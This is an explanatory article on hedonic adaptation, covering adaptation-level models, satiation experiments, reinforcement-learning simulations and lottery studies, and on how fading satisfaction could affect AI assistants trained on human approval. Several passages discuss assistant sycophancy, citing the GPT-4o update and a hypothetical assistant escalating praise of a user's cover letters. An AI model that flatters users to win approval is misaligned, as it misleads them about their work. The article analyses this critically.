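# Hedonic adaptation and AI assistants trained on human approval

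## What hedonic adaptation is and why it matters for training on approval

Hedonic adaptation is the weakening of a pleasant or unpleasant reaction as its cause persists or repeats. A pay rise soon feels like an ordinary salary, and the smell in a kitchen bothers the cook less than it bothers a visitor. People can also adapt to an AI assistant's praise. If someone uses an assistant to draft job applications, she may be charmed on the first day when it calls her cover letter thoughtful and unusually clear. A month later it still opens its replies with equally warm compliments, but she skips them, even though neither the praise nor her letters have changed. Companies train assistants partly on how people respond to them, so they have to decide whether the training should use her initial pleasure or her later indifference.

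The choice is not obvious, because either reaction can mislead. On day one she may have been enjoying a novelty that did not improve her letters. But people can also feel indifferent to something that still benefits them. Few feel grateful for central heating in their tenth winter with it, though they would miss it badly if it broke.

### Adaptation, treadmill and set point

Frederick and Loewenstein's *Hedonic Adaptation* (1999) defines the phenomenon as a reduction in the "affective intensity" of favorable and unfavorable circumstances, that is, in how good or bad they feel. The definition leaves open how far the reaction falls, and it concerns the reaction to one thing, not a person's overall happiness.

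The hedonic treadmill is the much stronger claim that gains and losses change happiness only briefly. Someone can adapt to compliments without her overall happiness returning to its earlier level. The job applicant may stop enjoying the praise within a week and still be happier for years because one of the letters got her a job. A person's set point is the level of well-being to which she tends to return. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) traces the term to a 1996 study of twins by the psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen.

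Researchers often blur the distinction between "treadmill" and "adaptation." *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* defines hedonic adaptation as the return to baseline, and *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* treats the two terms as synonyms. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, add that "adaptation" can mean either the measured return to a baseline or the psychological process behind it. Evidence against the treadmill can therefore be mistaken for evidence against adaptation. For example, a man who never fully recovers from losing his job is a counterexample to the treadmill, but he may still have got used to much of being unemployed.

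### From colors and weights to whole lives

The idea began in the study of perception, with the American psychologist Harry Helson's work on how people see color. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) recounts how his theory spread from there to the rest of psychology and eventually to economics. Its central concept is the adaptation level, the level of stimulation a person has become used to. A stimulus at that level draws no response, and people experience anything else as more or less than it. For example, someone who has handled only light boxes will find a ten-kilogram box heavy, but after a week of lifting thirty-kilogram boxes, the same box will feel light because their adaptation level has risen.

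Helson treated the adaptation level as an average of past stimuli, with no special place for recent ones, so that a fancy dinner last year counts as much as one last week. Frederick and Loewenstein set out a widely used refinement that gives recent experience more weight. Let $X_t$ be the amount of some good thing on day $t$ and $AL_t$ the adaptation level that day. Then

$$AL_t = a\,X_{t-1} + (1-a)\,AL_{t-1}$$

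and, in the simplest version, the feeling on day $t$ is the gap $X_t - AL_t$. The number $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the speed of adaptation. At $a = 1$ a person compares today only with yesterday. At $a = 0$ new experience never moves the standard at all.

The worked example covers one week with $a = 0.5$, for a person previously used to a level of 3. The good thing could be hours of sunshine or minutes of attention from a spouse.

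| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount received | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The person receives five units on both Tuesday and Friday. Tuesday feels good because they were used to three, but Friday feels slightly bad because Wednesday's twelve raised their standard. The amount stays at five from Friday to Sunday, and the feeling gradually moves back toward zero.

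Adaptation need not reduce a feeling to zero. Frederick and Loewenstein note that some experiences, such as eating an average pizza, are pleasant without any comparison, so they suggest adding a constant to the formula for how good or bad the experience is in itself. The constant would be small for an exam grade, since people judge grades mostly against other grades. We don't yet know whether a compliment from a machine is more like the pizza or the grade.

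In their 1971 essay "Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society", the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell extended Helson's theory of sensation, proposing that the same laws govern the pleasure people take in money and prestige. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, explain the proposal by comparing it to smell. The nose quickly stops registering a scent, and on this view the emotions adjust to a person's circumstances in much the same way. Brickman and Campbell also widened the set of comparisons people make. A worker judges this month's salary against last month's, but also against how the rest of life is going and what colleagues earn.

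If happiness depends on the gap between experience and adaptation level, a low adaptation level is an advantage. Brickman and his collaborators drew the odd conclusion, quoted by Luhmann and Intelisano, that the happiest adult is one who had "a moderately unhappy childhood". They described the treadmill as the need to seek "new levels of stimulation merely to maintain old levels of subjective pleasure", a line Stasiuk quotes in *Hedonic Treadmill*.

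In the original theory, everyone drifts back to neutral, neither happy nor unhappy. A 1978 study of lottery winners by Brickman and two colleagues helped make the idea famous. Diener and colleagues later revised the theory, dropping the neutral point and allowing set points to differ between people and change over time.

### Feeling good and judging well

An affective reaction is how pleasant something feels at the time, while an evaluation is a considered judgment of how good or useful it is. The job applicant's feelings about the compliment are an affective reaction, and her opinion of whether the assistant is any good at cover letters is an evaluation. Survey statisticians make a similar distinction about whole lives. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), which advises national statistics offices, defines life evaluation as a reflective assessment of a person's life or some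 aspect of it, and affect as feelings or emotional states, which surveys typically measure at a particular point in time.

Researchers distinguish feelings from life satisfaction because the two can change at different speeds. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* summarizes earlier studies which found that feelings recover sooner than life satisfaction after the death of a spouse or child. *Subjective Well-Being Across the Lifespan* (2023) draws the same contrast for major life events in general. A result about moods therefore can't be assumed to hold for satisfaction ratings, or vice versa. Klausen and colleagues think psychologists distinguish the two too sharply, since judging that their lives are going badly will usually make people feel worse.

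All of that evidence is about people's lives, and an opinion of a chatbot's cover letter is a much smaller matter, but the same distinction applies. When the applicant presses thumbs-up under a flattering reply, she may be recording a little pleasure or a considered opinion that the letter is ready to send, and the click is the same in both cases.

### How approval becomes reward

An AI assistant starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard three-step method for turning such a model into something people find helpful.

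Training on approval begins with people judging outputs. In a pairwise comparison, the model produces two answers to the same question and a human annotator picks the better one, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president is. One answer was just the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

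People cannot judge every answer that an assistant produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model assigns a score $r$ to each answer $y$ to a question $x$. In the formulation that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

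$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores are each expected to win half the time, and an answer that leads by 2 is expected to win about 88 percent of the time.

In the last step, training adjusts the assistant so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. The assistant has no contact with the annotators during this step, so whatever pleased them, for good reasons or bad, affects it only through these scores.

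*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that comparisons are popular because they are simple and don't require annotators to give answers an absolute score, but it warns against treating the choices as ground truth. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable annotators may disagree, and they can choose a confident wrong answer. One could add that past experience may have made an annotator more or less used to the kind of answer she is judging.

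### Who supplies the approval, and how much they have already seen

Training can respond to fading satisfaction only if some of the ratings come from people whose satisfaction has faded. Three sources of approval differ a good deal in this respect. We mostly have to infer each rater's past exposure from how the ratings are collected.

A paid annotator usually judges two answers soon after first reading them, without a month of daily use beforehand. After a few thousand comparisons, she has probably read more chatbot prose than most users ever will, and she may be sick of its habits. But she has read that prose as part of a job, often in answers to other people's questions. She hasn't had the same assistant praise her own work every morning, so she has little experience of an ongoing relationship with one.

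OpenAI reports that its April 25, 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users. A user may click after a single message or after years of use. If our applicant clicks on her first day and again on her thirtieth, the two clicks count the same unless the developer also looks up her history. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

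Return visits come from people who have already used the assistant. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful enough to come back to. This is a measure of success rather than a training reward, but such measures can still influence which model people end up with, because OpenAI tries out promising models on a small number of users and looks at usage patterns alongside thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. A return visit is also an imprecise sign of approval, since the applicant may be back on day thirty because she has another letter to write, and would have come back with or without the praise.

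### Ever stronger or ever newer

Suppose that faded reactions do find their way into the training signal. What kind of output would then earn the most approval?

Training that rewarded the applicant's reactions might favor ever-stronger outputs. If her pleasure depends on the gap between today's praise and the praise she is used to, then keeping that gap at a constant size $d$ means raising the praise by $a \times d$ every day, because her adaptation level rises by that much under the formula. With $a = 0.5$ and a gap of 2, the praise has to rise by one unit a day for as long as she uses the assistant. The assistant would have to move from "unusually clear" to "brilliant", and would eventually run out of stronger words.

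She may instead be tired of only that one compliment. A joke, a blunt criticism or a different layout for the letter might please her on day thirty as much as the praise did on day one. In that case, she would approve more of something different than of stronger praise, and the same training would keep favoring new outputs that are no more extreme than the old ones. The treadmill idea has always covered both intensity and novelty. The line Stasiuk quotes refers to new levels of stimulation, while Luhmann and Intelisano describe the treadmill as the pursuit of a constant stream of novel positive stimuli.

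Fading satisfaction could push a system toward ever-stronger outputs or toward ever-newer ones, and the difference matters in practice. Escalating praise would eventually mislead the applicant about her letters. Constant novelty might leave her with an assistant that keeps changing its manner when she only wanted a plain cover letter. Fading satisfaction may have neither effect if most of the ratings come from people who have not had time to get used to the assistant's outputs.

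## How and why enjoyment fades

Enjoyment can fade through several processes, which have different remedies. The job applicant may have stopped enjoying the compliments because she got used to a high level of praise, stopped caring how warm a reply is, grew tired of one phrase, or started hoping for something better than compliments. Whether stronger praise or something new would help depends on which of these happened. Much bigger pleasures fade too. Lyubomirsky (2011), in *Hedonic Adaptation to Positive and Negative Experiences*, mentions a new sports car and a job offer, as well as a failed romance as an unpleasant example.

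### Four ways to lose a pleasure

When a person's adaptation level shifts, she judges things by a new standard but stays as responsive as before to anything above or below it. A family that moves from a cramped flat to a house soon finds the house ordinary, but would still be delighted by an extra bedroom. Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate this with a prisoner. On arrival he is miserable in his seven-foot cell, and a nine-foot cell hardly seems better. Once he has got used to the small cell, he is less unhappy and also wants the larger one much more.

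That second effect rests on the assumption that people notice differences most near the level they are used to. Suppose the strength of a feeling is the square root of the gap between what a person has and what he is used to, and the man is still used to the 32-foot room he lived in before. The seven-foot cell is 25 feet shorter and feels like −5. The nine-foot cell is 23 feet shorter and feels like −4.8, so the larger cell is worth only 0.2 more to him. Once his adaptation level drops to seven feet, the small cell feels like 0 and the larger one like +1.4, so he values the same two feet about seven times as much as before.

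Desensitization makes people feel differences between stimuli less strongly. If prison had halved all the man's feelings without moving his standard, the two cells would feel like −2.5 and −2.4. He would suffer less, but he would also care less about getting the larger one. Someone who reads casualty figures every morning may come to react to a hundred deaths much as she does to ten. Frederick and Loewenstein open their chapter with the mountaineer Maurice Herzog, who recalled that the men on his Annapurna expedition eventually felt nothing at the crude operations performed there and could no longer judge how horrible the operations were.

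So two people can be equally bored by an assistant's answers but differ in how well they can compare those answers. If the applicant's adaptation level has shifted, she may find two draft letters unremarkable and still see clearly which is better. A desensitized reader might choose between them almost at random.

Satiation means enjoying a particular thing less because of repetition, and variety or a break can reverse it. A teenager who has played one song all week may groan when it comes on again but still like music as much as ever.

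Enjoyment can also fade because a person's aspirations rise, even if what she is used to stays the same. A runner who finishes her first ten-kilometer race in an hour may be thrilled. If she then trains to finish in 55 minutes, finishing in an hour again will disappoint her, even if she has never run faster. The same can happen to whole societies. Frederick and Loewenstein cite the observation that revolutions tend to break out just after conditions begin to improve, because people come to expect further progress and don't get it fast enough.

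A person can also have several standards at once. In another of Frederick and Loewenstein's examples, a woman earns $20,000 a year for six years, then $50,000 for two, then moves to a department that pays her $40,000. They think she is more likely to remember both earlier salaries than to have a single adaptation level somewhere between them. She would then feel well paid or badly paid depending on which salary came to mind.

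### What the satiation experiments found

Satiation is the easiest of these processes to study, because researchers can produce it in an afternoon. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, reviews the experiments, many of which use food. In the standard design, people taste several foods and rate how much they like each one, eat one of them until they choose to stop, then taste and rate them all again. Their liking falls much more for the food they ate than for the others. It also falls more for foods that share its flavor, texture, shape or smell. Researchers call this sensory-specific satiety.

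Fullness explains little of why a food becomes less enjoyable as people eat it. Liking can drop within a couple of minutes, too soon for digestion to matter, and the drop is not closely related to how many calories people have eaten. A new food can restore salivation at once, which is why people who want no more of the main course still want dessert. In one experiment, people ate over 40 percent more when each course of a four-course meal was a different food. In another, people who ate M&M's of one color grew more tired of that color than of the others, although all the colors taste the same.

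How long satiation lasts is less clear. In one experiment in *Variety Amnesia* (Galak, Redden and Kruger, 2009), people listened to the chorus of their favorite song 20 times. Their enjoyment had barely recovered even three weeks later, unless the researchers first asked them to recall other musicians they had heard since. Those who recalled them enjoyed the song as much as ever. Participants had heard plenty of other music but did not think of it until asked.

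Redden contrasts this with an experiment in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese dish once a week for five weeks and did not tire of it, apparently because a week was long enough for them to recover fully. The listeners had heard one chorus 20 times, whereas the macaroni eaters never had two servings in the same week. Together, the experiments suggest that satiation from well-spaced portions does not accumulate, but that satiation from an overdose can last. Frederick and Loewenstein describe an ice cream study that fits this reading, in which people ate a small serving of their chosen flavor on eight consecutive days and liked it less as the days went by. They wonder whether eight weekly servings would have had the opposite effect.

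Breaks help even within a single experience. When researchers interrupted a massage with pauses, people tired of it more slowly, although people asked beforehand chose to have no breaks. Pace also affects whether people want variety. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) reports three experiments that compared a variety of items with repetition of one item that people liked better. People preferred the variety when they consumed without stopping, but preferred to repeat the favorite when the researchers slowed them down.

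A fading reaction therefore doesn't always mean that the person wants something new. If the applicant writes twenty letters in one day, she may be sick of the compliment "thoughtful and unusually clear" by lunchtime, but it might go on pleasing her for months if she writes only one letter a week.

### What makes people tire faster

People tire of something faster when they notice the repetition. In *Reducing Satiation* (2008), an earlier paper by Redden, everyone ate the same assortment of jelly beans, labeled either by flavor, such as cherry and orange, or just as "jelly bean". Enjoyment fell more slowly with the flavor labels, which drew attention to the differences between the beans.

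Researchers have also increased satiation by making people think about how much they have had. People who counted their swallows while eating lost their enjoyment faster. In another experiment, people looked at a photograph of a beach for five minutes and then marked on a scale how much they had seen of it. Some were given a scale with numbers chosen to make their exposure seem high compared with other people's, and they enjoyed the photograph less when they saw it again. People who merely imagine eating 30 cubes of cheese, one after another, become less keen on real cheese. Distraction reduces satiation, and so does poor memory, as in people with amnesia.

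Redden infers that satiation is partly a judgment that one has been having the same thing over and over. If he is right, an assistant that opens every reply with the same compliment will tire people faster than one that varies the wording of equally warm compliments.

The evidence conflicts on whether people tire faster of strong stimuli or weak ones. Redden lists greater strength among the factors that speed up satiation, citing evidence that people tire sooner of strongly sweet or savory foods. But in one study he cites under the same heading, people who ate spaghetti bolognese on five occasions lost more of their liking for a lower-calorie version than for the regular one, which seems to point the other way. Redden also warns that classic research on habituation, the decline in a response as a stimulus repeats, found that it is slower for stronger stimuli. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*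 (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) lists this among ten established characteristics of habituation and adds that people or animals may not habituate at all to a very intense stimulus.

The disagreement may come partly from the word "strength", which can mean an intense flavor, more calories or a larger reward. An intense flavor makes repetition easier to notice, while a larger reward may keep mattering to people. It would be useful to know which of these strong praise resembles. Escalating praise would soon stop winning approval if people tire faster of lavish compliments than of mild ones, but each increase would win lasting approval if they tire more slowly.

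There is a little direct evidence about praise. Lloyd and colleagues treat smiles and praise as weak "sensory" rewards, which they expect to wear off much faster than food or water. They cite a review of studies in which an experimenter praised some people before a task. Praise during the task then improved their performance less than it did for people who had not been praised beforehand. The studies do not show whether the people praised earlier had habituated to praise or had satisfied a need for it.

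A habituated response recovers at least partly after a break, and an unrelated new stimulus can also revive it. But after several rounds of repetition and breaks, the response declines faster or further. A break from the assistant might restore the applicant's pleasure in its compliments, but perhaps for a shorter time after each break.

### When repetition increases liking

However, people often grow to like things. One form of this is the mere exposure effect, in which people who repeatedly see or hear something they first felt neutral about, such as photographs of strangers' faces or unfamiliar folk music, come to like it more. Most adults enjoy at least one thing every day that they once found unpleasant, such as coffee, beer or chili peppers. Frederick and Loewenstein also describe a researcher who offered cake doughnuts to workers at a remote Alaskan fish cannery on 13 occasions over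 29 days. The workers ate more of them as time went on.

In a study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell, people ate yogurt every day for a week. They expected to like it less and less, but came to like it more. In Kahneman and Snell's ice cream study, people liked the ice cream less after daily servings. The results most likely differed because the yogurt was unfamiliar and people could grow to like it, whereas people in the ice cream study had picked their own flavor and liked it from the start. Redden accepts that liking can rise while people are getting to know something, but he thinks nearly everyone eventually tires of nearly everything if they have enough of it.

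This pattern has exceptions. Frederick and Loewenstein cite a study of military aircrew who ate pemmican, a dried meat, during a survival exercise. Those who had eaten it before liked it more, even the minority who had found it pleasant the first time. Unpleasant reactions can also grow. In one study, first-year students found dormitory noise more annoying at the end of the year than in the first few weeks. In another, the share of residents near a new highway who thought they would never adjust to the noise rose from 30 percent in the fourth month to 52 percent in the sixteenth. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that irregular noise may be harder to get used to than a constant drone.

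People also differ in how their enjoyment changes. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) sorts people into three groups by whether their enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily or drops early. A person's pattern for one stimulus predicted their pattern for a new one. An average curve of declining enjoyment may therefore describe few people.

The yogurt study also shows that a developer could not learn how users will feel next month by asking them today. People who taste yogurt overestimate how soon they will tire of it, while shoppers underestimate how much they will tire of a product once they own it. An applicant who dislikes an assistant's dry manner on the first day may be fond of it by the thirtieth, and she probably would not have predicted the change.

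### Why a reward might adapt

It would be hard to see why natural selection kept hedonic adaptation if it only made people less happy. Redden points out that an animal that tires of one food will look for others, and so get a wider range of nutrients. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest two further benefits. Adaptation weakens strong feelings such as fear, which harm the body if they last. It also keeps people alert to changes that they can do something about. For example, a prisoner who has got used to his cell stops wearing himself out over the freedom he cannot have and starts trying to get a bigger cell.

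Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested a related idea with simulations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a simple program called an agent tries out actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions pay. They separated the objective reward, which measures how well the agent is really doing, from the subjective reward, which is the signal it learns from. They then looked for the subjective reward that would lead an agent to collect the most objective reward over its lifetime. Their formula is

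$$f = w_1\,r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

Here $f$ is the subjective reward and $r$ the objective reward on one step. $Q$ is the agent's current estimate of what its chosen action is worth in its present situation, counting both immediate and later rewards. The aspiration level $\rho$ is a target that the designer sets. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much the agent learns from the reward itself, from the comparison with its expectations and from the comparison with its aspiration level.

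After each step the agent revises its estimate:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(f + \gamma\,Q' - Q)$$

$Q'$ is the value of the best action available next, $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. The middle term of the subjective reward works much like an adaptation level. The first time an agent finds food, it does not expect any, so it gets the full benefit. That raises $Q$, so the same food brings less subjective reward on the next visit. The aspiration term does not fade. If the aspiration is 0.9, a reward of 1 exceeds it by 0.1 on both the first visit and the hundredth.

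The main experiments used a small grid of squares with walls, food, poison and a few traps. Food gave one point, poison took one away, and all other squares gave nothing. For each kind of subjective reward, Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration level that worked best. The table gives the average number of points the best agents collected. The runs differ in length, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

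| Environment | Reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid with scarce food | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

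An aspiration helps because it makes the agent dissatisfied with empty squares. In a simplified version, four squares lie in a row, with the agent at one end and the food at the other. An ordinary agent gets 0 on every empty square, so it has no reason to prefer a new square to an old one and wanders back and forth until it finds the food by chance. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets −0.95 on each empty square, so it learns to value that square below zero and moves to an untried one, which it still values at zero. It reaches the food almost at once, gets 0.05 there and stays.

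Expectations help when the food moves because they lower the value the agent has learned for the old location. Receiving $f$ on every step forever is worth $f/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an ordinary agent sitting at the food learns to value that square at $1/0.01 = 100$, while the agent with an aspiration of 0.95 values it at $0.05/0.01 = 5$. When the food moves, the ordinary agent has to unlearn a value of 100 while receiving zeros, and in the simulation it had still not found the food 50 steps later. The other agent has to unlearn a value of only 5 while receiving −0.95 a step, so it soon leaves. If the subjective reward also includes expectations, the value settles at about 1.04, and the agent leaves even sooner.

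High aspirations can also backfire. In a simplified version of the large grid, the agent returned to its starting square each time it ate. That square never met the agent's aspiration, so its value kept falling. Eventually the agent began to avoid the food because eating led back to the start. Even when it was next to the food, it took three steps to reach it instead of one. Expectations corrected this because, once the agent had learned to expect something bad at the start, a reward of zero there counted as a pleasant surprise.

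Aspirations did not help when the options were too alike. Dubey and colleagues tested agents on ten slot machines. The best machine gave 1 point on average, and the others gave between 0.87 and 0.97. Agents with an aspiration collected about as many points as agents without one, but received much less subjective reward throughout.

Dubey and colleagues assume that an agent's momentary happiness equals its subjective reward. On that assumption, the agents that collected the most points were moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration below zero would be content on empty squares and probably never find the food. In a game where the slot machines' payouts constantly drifted, the most successful agent's aspiration rose a little on every step. It earned more and more, while its subjective reward kept falling. Dubey and colleagues compare this to the split between liking and wanting, in which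 people go on pursuing things they no longer enjoy.

The simulations give stronger evidence that aspirations are useful than that adaptation is. When the food stayed in one place and the agent had to find its way back after each meal, expectations alone gave it almost no benefit. They helped mainly when food was scarce or moved around. Dubey and colleagues also tuned each aspiration to its environment. Natural selection might do that for a species in a stable habitat, but less easily for people whose circumstances change within a lifetime. In a fixed slot-machine game, a standard algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty beat every agent with an aspiration, so dissatisfaction may be a simple substitute for a better way of exploring. None of this shows that human happiness follows the formula, because the successful agents' "lower happiness" follows from how the researchers defined happiness.

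### Happiness and surprise

The term $r - Q$ is close to what researchers call a reward prediction error, the difference between what someone gets and what she expected. There is some evidence linking these errors to people's happiness. In 2014 the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues published a study of 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) describes the game, in which players chose between a sure amount and a gamble in each of 30 rounds and rated their current happiness every two or three rounds. Recent prediction errors strongly predicted the ratings. A player who won after expecting to lose tended to be happier than her winnings alone would suggest.

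Daswani and Leike propose that happiness simply is a prediction error. In their definition, an agent's happiness on one step is

$$r + \gamma\,\hat{V}_{\text{after}} - \hat{V}_{\text{before}}$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the agent's estimate of all the reward still to come, before and after it learns what has just happened. They give the example of Mary, who receives a free drink on a budget flight and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small gain, but her estimate of the future collapses, so she is unhappy. It follows from the definition that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero. If its estimates are correct, good and bad surprises cancel out, however much reward it receives. This is the treadmill in its purest form.

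The phone data do not show whether the definition is right, and Daswani and Leike call their own comparison inconclusive. When they fitted the definition to the players' ratings, the average correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for the model that Rutledge and colleagues had used and 0.59 for a model in which happiness depends only on the player's total winnings. The average expected reward in the game was close to zero, so winning points and doing better than expected were nearly the same thing. The ratings also covered only a few minutes of play for points, which is very different from a month of writing letters with an assistant.

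Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses prediction errors to explain why people lose interest in goals once they reach them. He considers agents that choose their own goals, and proposes that they choose those from which they expect the most positive surprise. The pull of a goal is then

$$U = V - \hat{V}$$

where $V$ is how much reward pursuing the goal would really bring and $\hat{V}$ is how much the agent thinks it would bring. While the agent is still learning to solve a maze, it underestimates the value of trying, and the gap draws it on. Once it knows the way, the gap closes and the maze loses its interest. An agent that only maximized reward would walk the same maze forever. Gershman also describes a version in which the agent keeps some interest in rewards it fully expects, much as people go on enjoying an average pizza.

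Gershman lists hedonic adaptation among the findings that fit his proposal, including the falling appeal of a food that people eat repeatedly. But surprise cannot fully explain satiation, because a rest should not make a solved maze interesting again. Macaroni tastes good again after a week, although nobody has forgotten its taste. The people who had tired of their favorite song enjoyed it again after thinking about other music, without learning or forgetting anything about the song. Prediction errors explain a shifting adaptation level much better than they explain satiation. If the applicant is indifferent because she knows exactly what the assistant will say, a week away will do little for her, and only an unexpected reply will please her. The week away may be enough if she is merely sated, even if the assistant doesn't change.

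## What lasts after a large gain

People recover their taste for macaroni within a week, but we can learn little from such small pleasures about large improvements in someone's life. If one of the applicant's letters gets her a much better job, the strong form of the treadmill theory predicts that she will end up no happier than before. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* (2024) attributes the view that adaptation is "quick, complete, and inevitable" to Lykken and Tellegen. Researchers have since tested that view on people who won lotteries, moved into better houses, married, lost their jobs or became disabled, and the results support a much weaker claim.

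### The Illinois lottery winners

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery, seven of them a million dollars, and 22 controls from the same areas. They compared both groups with 29 people paralyzed in accidents. Everyone rated their general happiness and how much they enjoyed ordinary pleasures such as eating breakfast, hearing a joke or getting a compliment. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 5.

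| | Lottery winners | Controls | Accident victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present happiness | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Everyday pleasure | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

Adaptation-level theory had led Brickman and his colleagues to expect that winning a fortune would add little to a person's happiness. The win should raise the person's standard, so that everyday pleasures such as breakfast seem dull by comparison, and the luxuries that the money buys should soon seem ordinary too. As the theory predicts, the winners enjoyed everyday pleasures significantly less than the controls did, and they were only slightly happier, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. But the theory also implies that people who have just been through a terrible accident should enjoy everyday pleasures more than usual, and the accident victims did not enjoy them more than the controls did. The victims remembered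 their lives before the accident as unusually happy, but these memories did not make them happier in the present.

People who buy lottery tickets may already enjoy breakfast less than other people do. Brickman and his colleagues checked this in a second study, which compared people who bought tickets with people who did not. They also varied whether the interview drew attention to the lottery. They concluded that neither difference could explain the winners' answers.

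The researchers interviewed each person only once, after the event, so nobody knows how happy the winners were before they won or in the week they heard the news. The winners' ratings would look the same whether they had been overjoyed for six months and then got used to the money, or the money had never made them happier. Many of the people the researchers approached declined to take part, and those who agreed may have been unusually cheerful or miserable.

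The groups were also very small. Researchers often measure differences in happiness in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers are spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. With 22 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of half a standard deviation. The study would fail to distinguish a true gap of less than about 0.6 from chance more than half the time, so it could have missed a real and worthwhile gain.

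The study of lottery winners and accident victims did find an effect of paralysis. Diener and colleagues calculated from the original data that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, a difference that most psychologists would consider large. Yet many retellings claimed that such events make little difference to happiness. Schimmack's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a review of research on subjective well-being, quotes Diener's own influential 1984 article: "Lottery winners are no happier, and quadriplegics no less happy, than normal controls." The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* asked whether a lottery can buy happiness and answered "No", citing the study.

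The retellings probably caught on because an average of 2.96 is above the middle of the scale, and most people would have guessed far lower for someone newly paralyzed. Diener and colleagues point out that this surprise is evidence about people's guesses, not about adaptation. To test for adaptation, researchers have to compare accident victims with people who had no accident, or preferably compare the victims' happiness before and after the accident.

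### Random prizes in Sweden

*Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018), a much larger study, compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chances but randomly won different amounts. For each large-prize winner in a monthly subscription lottery, the researchers picked four players of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets that month and won nothing. The other winners had bought scratch cards that won them an appearance on television, where a further draw determined their prize.

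Statistics Sweden mailed the players a questionnaire in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draws. The letter did not mention lotteries, so that people would not answer as lottery winners. Of those surveyed, 3,362 people (69 percent) responded, and the researchers found no sign that winning more money made people more or less likely to reply. The researchers had published their analysis plan before they saw any answers, which left them little room to select favorable results.

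The table shows the effect they found for every $100,000 won after tax. The last column shows where someone in the middle of a line of 100 people, ordered from the lowest rating to the highest, would end up after winning $500,000, assuming that the ratings follow a bell curve and each extra dollar has the same effect.

| Measure | Gain per $100,000, in standard deviations | Place in line after winning $500,000 |
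|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with personal finances | 0.067 | 63rd |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.037 | 57th |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 53rd |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 53rd |

The gains in happiness and mental health are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain in life satisfaction is real but modest. Even with half a million dollars, our winner would be behind 43 of the other people in the line.

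A lump sum is hard to compare with an income, so Lindqvist and colleagues also converted each prize into the yearly payment it could fund for 20 years. On that basis, $100,000 is worth about $6,000 a year, and the typical household in the sample had $47,000 a year to spend before the win. The extra money raised life satisfaction by about as much as one would expect from comparing richer and poorer Swedes. It raised happiness and mental health by only about a third of what the same comparison would predict. Richer people's better moods must therefore come largely from something other than the money itself, such as whatever helped them earn it.

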